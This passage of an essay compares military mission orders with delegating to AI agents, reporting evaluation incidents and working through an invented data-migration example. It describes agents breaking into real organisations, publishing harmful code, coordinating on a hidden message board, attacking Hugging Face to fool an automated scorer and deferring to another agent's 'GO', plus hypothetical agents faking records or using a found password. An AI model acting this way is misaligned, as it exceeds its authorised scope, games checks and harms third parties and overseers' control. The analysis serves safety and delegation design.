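After OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack, Anthropic searched the records of its own security evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in incidents going back to April. The two organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins.

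In the evaluations, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm running the exercises, the machines were connected to the internet. Models that reached real companies treated them as part of the exercise. Such exercises normally include realistic details, so a convincing company website was little evidence that the company was real.

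Better evidence turned up later in each incident, and the three models responded differently.

| Model | Runs | How it interpreted signs that the target was real | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and in two decided the company must be part of the exercise | Continued the attack |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered early on that it might be on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to a simulation | Published harmful code, which ran on 15 real systems |
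| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded late in the run that the target was real | Stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the code would be wrong if the internet were real. It then took the 2026 date on the systems as evidence that someone had staged them. It needed an account to publish the code and an email address to open the account, so it tried to get money for a phone number to register an address. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

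The German test for departing from an order applies here as it did to Kluck on the Marne. Had Anthropic known that its models could reach these companies, it would obviously not have told them to attack. Opus 4.7 had enough information to apply the test but kept going. The research model stopped, but only after scanning about 9,000 targets and breaking into one.

Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That seems fair for the early part of each run, because the models were acting on what Anthropic had told them, but much less fair for the later conduct of Opus 4.7. Anthropic also warns that the table doesn't prove newer models behave better, since the three models faced different scenarios.

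The most useful lesson Anthropic drew is that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems it could and couldn't attack. Such a limit would have worked even though Anthropic's description of the environment was false, because an agent told to attack two named machines doesn't need to know whether a third is real. AISI's evaluators left a similar gap by giving no rules for internet use.

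### The attack on Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for the public. AI agents attacked it while OpenAI was evaluating them on ExploitGym, a set of security challenges. Each agent had to break into a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

Some of the challenges may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on their tasks found a way to message each other through a shared server, and 93 percent of the challenges they discussed there were among those 198. They also found a way onto the internet. By 11 July, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, where they got into dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

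Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had found them, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents gained nothing from days of intrusion.

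OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, says that some agents joined for solutions and others for credentials or computing resources, but that the most common reason was to understand the scorer. An agent may well have joined to find an answer and stayed because it was worried about the scorer.

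The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, some very long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their explanation of the motive is the best available, but it relies on what the agents under investigation wrote while they worked, and agents don't always write down their reasons.

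The incident combines several kinds of command failure. Agents given impossible challenges were in much the same position as Reinhard Höhn's employees given unreachable goals. OpenAI says the agents rarely gave up, and that some tried riskier methods as they spent more effort.

Many of the agents also knew they were exceeding their orders. One wrote that its task was to attack the assigned software and that harming an outside company would be unauthorized, and it paused. Then another agent, which had no more authority than the first, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Agents with unrelated tasks converged on the company, much as generals with no duty to Kameke marched toward the sound of his guns at Spicheren. Those generals, however, were joining a battle against their own enemy, which the company was not.

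Other agents read the message board, called the attack unethical and left, and at least one tried to stop a transfer of private data. Copies of a model therefore don't always fail together. But the message board gave them another way to fail together, because an agent that had made a bad decision could persuade others that had hesitated.

OpenAI missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. When the shared server failed in early July, the leaders responsible for the response didn't know about the message board, and the evaluations resumed. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that a June alert also failed to stop an evaluation. A commander can hardly withdraw a subordinate's freedom without hearing that the subordinate has abused it. OpenAI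 calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but this estimate may be generous because OpenAI improved the monitors after the breach, knowing what had happened.

OpenAI also found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded agents for probing their environment for ways to cheat, and that this may have contributed. The Prussian General Staff made a similar mistake when it praised Prince Friedrich Karl's failed attack on Missunde for its enterprise. OpenAI is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task looks broken, and to distrust instructions from agents without authority. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

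### How much freedom users give agents

Most work with agents is less eventful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own research staff used coding agents between January and July, and grouped tasks by how long each would have taken a person. Among the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group, more than half involved at least one human intervention.

An intervention could mean that a researcher corrected a mistake, answered a question or changed her mind. OpenAI's figure doesn't separate these, and an automated classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, but the figure still gives some idea of how much supervision is involved. If exactly half of such tasks need no intervention, and each task's need for help is independent of the others, a researcher running four at once would have a 1 in 16 chance of not having to intervene in any of them, even if all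 four succeeded.

Researchers also made the largest decisions themselves. By mid-August their agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, but high-level planning was a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI says that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The researchers delegated tasks but still decided their purpose, which left the agents less freedom than Grant gave Sherman.

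Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code users found that the share who let the agent act without approving each step rose from about 20 percent to more than 40 percent as users gained experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, according to the study's text as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

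Anthropic infers from this that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Only about one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted working turns lasted 42 minutes or more. But METR measured human working time, and an agent may do five hours of human work in much less. A 50 percent success rate is also too low to justify leaving an agent alone with anything important, so users who keep interrupting may have judged the risks correctly.

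Users' caution may also depend on the work. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and Anthropic suggests two possible reasons: the number of users had doubled, and people back from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. If the second reason is right, people are matching their control to the stakes, as a commander should.

### How often, and compared with what

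The four cases don't show how often broad tasks go well. Sumner's port succeeded, but one success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 percent, and a company is more likely to publish a successful port than an abandoned one. Failures, in turn, are more likely to be reported than uneventful work. Anthropic says that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and almost none of those hours lead to an incident report or a blog post.

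Anthropic's review of its evaluations found 6 runs with a real intrusion among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. But the total counts runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and many of those may never have led an agent anywhere near a real company. If only 600 had done so, the rate among them would have been 1 in 100. The agents were also performing attacks on purpose, without the safeguards that Anthropic gives its customers, so we can't infer much from either rate about an agent booking rooms.

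The reports also don't show what the same agents would have done with detailed orders. The agents that replaced Bun's faulty functions with empty ones already had a long written guide. The instruction "only to Slack" was about as specific as an instruction can be. An ExploitGym challenge specified its target, and an agent acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face wasn't that target. Vague goals alone don't explain these failures, though more steps in the orders might have prevented some of them.

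A company can rerun an agent with different instructions, which historians can't do with a commander like Kluck at the Marne. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. With the standing instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate of these attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so nobody can tell how much the wording contributed.

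OpenAI warns that an agent won't necessarily misbehave again in a rerun, because its choices vary and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. Researchers would need many reruns of each version of the order. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish, among other things, whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. Only OpenAI can currently arrange such tests for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because it never released the model and has quarantined its weights.

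## Writing a broad mandate for an AI agent

Anyone who uses an agent can rewrite its instructions, though few can retrain its model or rebuild the software around it. The agent reads those instructions alongside its developer's standing guidance on how much to infer, when to ask and where to stop. Knowing that guidance helps a user decide what a mandate can leave out.

### What developers tell their agents about discretion

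On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the published description of how it wants its models to behave. The revision rests on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Armies give much the same reason for using commander's intent.

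Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite mistakes a model can make with instructions. If it follows them only literally, it fails in cases nobody foresaw, and if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", it replaces the user's judgment with its own. OpenAI's answer is to let the model raise a concern but leave the decision to the user. It can warn a user that he may regret sending an angry email, but it can't treat that prediction as his decision not to send it.

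Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who has told ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate fondant, ChatGPT should ask him once to confirm, then place the order if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should order them without asking. Read literally, his instruction might cover both orders, but its purpose covers only the fondant.

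OpenAI is much stricter about scope. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* required an agent and its user to agree on which sub-goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable (such as money spent or data used), and when the agent had to pause. Every scope also needed a time after which the agent would stop. Even if leaving the scope seemed to be in the user's interest, the agent had to stay within it, report the problem and ask. According to Clubic, the new version still forbids an agent to cross its limits for the user's benefit.

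An agent that follows the Model Spec has much of an American lieutenant's freedom to choose methods, but it doesn't share his freedom to depart from orders when he can't reach his superiors. Its scope stays fixed until the user changes it.

Since the October revision, users can waive OpenAI's rule that agents must control their side effects and tell users about them. It used to be a "root" rule, which nobody outside the company can override. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that OpenAI also clarified its guidance on authorization and on trade-offs between goals. Mowshowitz regrets that users can now waive the rule, though he mentions an argument that this changes little, given what users could already authorize. Phrases like "whatever it takes" are risky in a mandate because an agent might read them as a waiver of the rule.

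Some limits hold even then. In another example from Clubic, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT can't invent a death, so it has to tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers this obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be whether ChatGPT could mention a real funeral unrelated to the trip.

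Anthropic guides its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as rules of action and the constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. In military terms, OpenAI relies more on something like rules of engagement, and Anthropic more on something like the Army's ethic, which soldiers are supposed to absorb so that it guides them where no rule applies. Rules make it easier to check whether an agent complied, while character may carry over better to unforeseen cases but will be harder for a user to predict.

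CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Agents from both companies went outside their scope in AISI's July tests. Users should therefore write down any limit they care about, even if the developer's document already implies it.

### Authority and boundaries

Most of OpenAI's Model Spec is instructions to the model, so users learn little from it about their own role. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), covers both sides. It defines delegation as a series of decisions that transfer authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Both parties need clear roles and boundaries, "clarity of intent", and some way of establishing trust.

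"Intelligent AI Delegation" distinguishes atomic execution, in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from open-ended delegation, in which it can break up the objective and choose its own sub-goals. The choice depends on the task. The paper's list of eleven task characteristics overlaps with the factors commanders weigh when they set the level of control, but it adds some that matter more for software, such as how easy the result is to verify and whether it can be undone. If a piece of work fails, the delegator can give it to another agent if it is reversible, but work that is both irreversible and critical must stop or go to a human.

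The table compares both documents with the parts of a mission order.

| Part of a mission order | OpenAI, October 2025 text | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The model infers it from wording, context and history | Part of the definition of delegation |
| End state | The user supplies it | An outcome that someone can verify precisely |
| Method | The agent chooses within the agreed scope | Anything from a strict specification to a free choice of sub-goals |
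| Limits | Sub-goals, tools, cost, time and data | Permissions that cover only the task |
| When the order no longer fits | Stay in scope, report and ask | Reassign the work, stop it or call a human, depending on what can be undone |

OpenAI's sample record of a scope and the final specification described by Tomašev and colleagues help least with stating a task's purpose. The U.S. Army describes Auftragstaktik as giving subordinates a clearly defined goal, the resources to reach it and a time frame. OpenAI's sample has fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, which cover resources and time, but any account of the goal would have to go under "additional details". Tomašev and colleagues require the specification to define roles, resource boundaries, the frequency of progress reports and proof of the agent's ability, but they don't list the reason for the task.

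They also want every task to have a precise test of its outcome before anyone delegates it. If the outcome is too subjective or takes too much work to check, the delegator should split the task further until each piece can be tested. This makes sense in the open market they have in mind, where agents bid for work from strangers and payment depends on proof. It fits mission command poorly, because the purpose of an operation is often the hardest part to test. A manager who splits "keep the customers' trust" into twenty measurable pieces may achieve all of them and still lose the customers' trust. Their framework is a design, so there is no evidence yet of how well such splitting works.

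### Three versions of one task

The following example is invented. A company that installs and repairs heating systems wants to move 240,000 customer records from one hosting company to another. An operations manager gives the job to an AI agent at 18:00 on a Friday. She could write out the steps:

1. Set the old database to read-only.
2. Export all customer records to a file.
3. Copy the file, and customers' scanned service reports, to the new host.
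4. Import the file into the new database.
5. Check that both databases hold the same number of records.
6. Connect the repair desk's software to the new database.
7. Report when you have finished.

This is a sensible plan. Making the old database read-only, for instance, prevents anyone from changing a record after the agent has copied it.

She could also write a bare goal: "Get our customer records onto the new host by Monday morning."

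Or she could write a mission order:

- Situation: Our contract with the old host ends in three weeks. The repair desk takes calls from customers without heating at all hours, including this weekend, and adds notes to their records.
- Purpose: My department wants to leave the old host before the contract ends. The company wants the desk to be able to help any customer at any hour this winter, and that matters more than finishing this weekend.
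- End state: By 08:00 on Monday, the desk is working from the new host. Every record and scan is there, including the weekend's notes, and the old copy is intact.
- Key tasks: Keep the desk able to read and add notes throughout, because customers will be calling. Try the move on a sample first, because mistakes are cheap to fix then. Keep a way back to the old host, in case we find a fault later.
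- Limits: Use only the migration account, even if you find other passwords. Don't delete anything on the old host. Don't send records anywhere except the new host. Don't spend more than $500.
- Stopping and reporting: Send me your plan before you start, then report at 10:00 and 20:00 each day. Ask me before doing anything you can't undo or anything outside these limits. If I don't answer, leave the desk on the old host. If the two copies don't match by 20:00 on Sunday, leave the desk on the old host and stop.

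The purpose goes two levels up, as nesting requires. "Leave the old host" is the department's reason for the task, and "help any customer at any hour" is the company's reason for caring how the department does it. The agent can tell from the second reason that it can miss Monday's deadline but can't cut off the desk. Neither shorter version includes this, and the bare goal makes the deadline look most important.

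### Two surprises

On Friday night, the new database rejects 1,900 of the records because they have no installation date. The company uses that date to decide whether a customer gets free repairs under guarantee.

The agent also finds that the old host limits outgoing transfers to 10 megabytes a second. At that speed, copying the 3 terabytes of scans will take about 83 hours, and only 62 hours remain before Monday at 08:00. In a settings file, the agent finds a password for the finance department's backup system, which holds a copy of everything and has no such limit. With the password, the agent could finish on Saturday.

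Suppose a literal agent does what its mandate explicitly requires and avoids only what the mandate explicitly forbids, while a purposeful agent tries to serve what it understands to be the mandate's purpose.

| Surprise | Instruction | Literal agent | Purposeful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected records | Steps | Stops when the counts differ, with the old database still read-only | Guesses whether to unlock the database, leave records out or fill in dates |
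| Rejected records | Bare goal | Fills in a made-up date and reports success | Looks for an honest fix, but may switch the desk over without the 1,900 records to meet the deadline |
| Rejected records | Mission order | Leaves the desk on the old host and reports | Sets the new database to accept blank dates, checks the records and carries on |
| Finance password | Steps | Copies until Tuesday, with the old database still read-only | May see the password as a faster way to do step 3 |
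| Finance password | Bare goal | Uses it | Weighs the deadline against a rule it has to guess |
| Finance password | Mission order | Leaves it alone and stops copying on Sunday evening | Leaves it alone, reports the delay on Friday evening and proposes another plan |

The list of steps fails because its first step is safe only if the rest follow quickly. Once the agent stops, the desk can't save notes until someone reads the report and unlocks the database, which might not happen until Monday. The literal agent has followed its instructions. A purposeful agent might unlock the database, but only if it knows that the desk works at weekends.

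The bare goal leaves both agents free to find a way around the rejected records. The literal agent takes the easiest way, as some of Sumner's agents did with their empty functions. All the records reach the new host by Monday, but 1,900 customers may lose their guarantees.

Under the mission order, the purposeful agent can use its freedom well when the scans run late. Without the scans, the records come to about 2.4 gigabytes, assuming 10 kilobytes each, and would take four minutes to copy. The agent can propose that the desk start Monday on the new host and look up scans on the old one until Tuesday. That plan falls short of the end state, so the agent has to ask the manager. If the manager doesn't answer, the desk stays on the old host and customers notice nothing.

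At 20:00 on Sunday, the same order makes the literal agent abandon a copy that had 33 hours left to run and was harming nobody. The manager meant to prevent a rushed switch late on Sunday night, but wrote a sentence that also stopped the copying.

Even so, the worst result under the mission order is a delay. The bare goal can lead to false records or a break-in to the finance system, depending on the agent, and she usually can't tell beforehand which kind she has. An agent that fully followed the Model Spec would ask before using the password under any of the three versions, but GPT-6 Astra misused a credential in OpenAI's own simulation, which is reason enough to include one line stating the limit.

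These outcomes follow from how the example defines the two agents. A real agent might take one sentence literally and follow the purpose of the next, and only trials could show how often each result occurs. The mission order also helps because its author guessed that the agent might find a password. If she hadn't, she would have relied on the more general line about using only the migration account. Like a list of permitted targets, that line doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the temptation or describing the situation correctly.

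### The backbrief

The manager's order requires a plan before the agent starts. OpenAI's Model Spec has a close equivalent, in which a user asks for a business trip to London with a hotel near Canary Wharf and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first lists its plan, including a budget of $4,000, a 24-hour limit on completing the bookings, and an assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights. Then it asks whether this is right. The user had mentioned none of those three details and can correct them before the agent books anything.

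A backbrief should cover more than the agent's plan, because a plan describes only what the agent will do if events go as expected. As in Shattuck's training method, the manager should also ask how the agent would handle a few surprises, such as the copy not being finished by Sunday evening. It would reply that it will stop copying, and she could fix her sentence on Friday instead of discovering the mistake on Monday.

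Asking the agent whether everything is clear would probably not reveal this. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior person from speaking up. It can also lead the senior person to assume the junior one knows more than they do, and so to leave things out of the request. They think AI agents may be reluctant to challenge a request because their training inclines them to please people and follow instructions. The manager will learn more by asking which of her limits the agent expects to be a problem.

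She can also give the same order to five fresh agents and compare their plans, which no battalion commander can do. If one plans to leave out former customers and four don't, "every record" is ambiguous. Agreement among the plans would reassure her more if at least one of the five agents ran on a different model.

The trial run is another check on the agent's understanding. About 0.8 percent of the records have no installation date. If the agent tries the move on 100 random records, the chance of including at least one of these is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. With 500 records, the chance is 98 percent. The larger sample takes almost no extra work and would probably reveal the problem while the manager was still at her desk.

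More checking isn't always better. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them by habit. In 2025, OpenAI gave the same reason for avoiding scopes so narrow that users must keep confirming trivial actions. If the agent asked for approval every hour, the manager would get 62 requests over the weekend, and by Sunday she might approve the use of the finance password without reading the message. Under her order, she instead reviews the plan, four or five scheduled reports, and any action that can't be undone or that crosses a limit.

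### Passing the order to further agents

The agent might split the job among three others, one to copy the records, one to compare the copies and one to switch the desk's software. It then becomes a commander itself, and can give bad orders. If it tells the second agent to "make the record counts match", that agent could follow the instruction correctly by adding 1,900 empty records, because the first agent left out the purpose.

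People who accept an authority usually have a "zone of indifference", a range of requests they carry out without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current AI models have one too, bounded mainly by their safety training and standing instructions. They argue that it becomes dangerous in a chain of agents, because each agent passes on a request that looks harmless and small misunderstandings are carried to the end. They want agents to notice when an apparently safe request is ambiguous in its context, and then question whoever sent it or ask for a human to check.

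An agent that delegates work should give the next agent its task, the reason for it, and an exact copy of the manager's purpose and limits. If each agent instead restates the intent in its own words and preserves the meaning nine times in ten, the chance that the meaning survives three restatements is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. Each agent should also keep a stored copy to reread, in case a line drops out of its working record during a long job.

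Permissions, by contrast, should shrink at each step. In 2025 OpenAI required every further agent to operate under the same scope as the first and to obey later changes, such as an order to stop. Tomašev and colleagues would give each agent only the permissions its part of the work needs. In the example, the agent that compares the copies needs only to read both databases, so it wouldn't be able to add empty records. Narrow permissions also limit the damage if an agent acts on text in a customer's email that looks like instructions.

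An agent also shouldn't be able to escape its limits by delegating. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec has a note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. An agent that wants more freedom has to ask its manager, not a fellow agent like the one that posted "GO" during the Hugging Face attack. Under the Model Spec's 2025 ranking, a model's own messages and its tools' output have no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it.

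Tomašev and colleagues also propose liability firebreaks, which are set points in a chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or halt and ask the human for new authority. An agent can accept liability only if a company or an insurer backs it, so inside one company the agent would have to halt. The manager could require a halt before any agent hires an outside service, for instance to convert old scans, because the service's software would then see customers' data.

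The manager still can't watch every agent. In the proposed scheme, each agent checks the one below it and passes a signed report upward, so she would mostly be checking how well the first agent checks the others. Every report can look good even if the check at the bottom was bad. She could guard against this by opening thirty records herself on Monday morning. Otherwise she risks what Tomašev and colleagues, following earlier work, call a moral crumple zone, in which a person with no real control over the outcome is there mainly to take the blame.

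### When limits become steps

An experienced manager might complain that the mission order is longer than the list of steps and contains more instructions. If the order sets enough limits, she may feel that she has written a detailed order after all.

The number of instructions is a poor measure of the agent's freedom, though, because most limits rule out only some methods, while a step picks one. Under the order, the agent decides whether to copy everything at once or in batches, how to catch the weekend's notes, what to do about blank dates and when to switch the desk over. The seven steps settle nearly all of these questions.

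A limit becomes a step when it leaves only one method. "Use the old host's export tool, on Friday night, in batches of 1,000" is a method phrased as a restriction. One way to spot such steps is to ask whether the instruction would still be right if the plan failed. The ban on using other people's passwords would be, but a rule about batches of 1,000 might need to change after the first slow transfer. The Sunday deadline for stopping turned out to be part limit and part step.

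A second test comes from the American field regulations of 1905, under which an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's independent authority, "but nothing more". By this test, an agent needs a longer order than a lieutenant, whose rank, training and regulations have already settled most of what he may do on his own. The agent has no authority over this company's records until she gives it an order and an account. The order needs her spending limit because nothing else tells the agent whose money it can use. It doesn't need advice on how to compare two databases, because the agent probably knows that better than she does.

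The complaint is still partly right, because models follow one stated requirement more reliably than nineteen, as Yang and colleagues found. Every unnecessary limit therefore makes the agent less likely to follow the necessary ones. The manager can shorten the list by having software enforce some of it. If the migration account can't delete anything on the old host, the order needn't mention deletion. The line about passwords is harder to replace with software, because a password the agent finds can give it access that restrictions on the migration account don't cover.

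Parts of the job may also call for a detailed order. Switching the desk's software takes a few minutes, has to happen in the right sequence and affects people who are on the phone. The manager could write out the steps for that part and leave the rest open, as commanders do in an air assault. Some jobs need no mission order. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that short, predictable tasks with little at stake should skip their whole procedure, because the overhead could outweigh the benefit of the task. If the office manager only wants an agent to book an empty room, a one-sentence request is enough.
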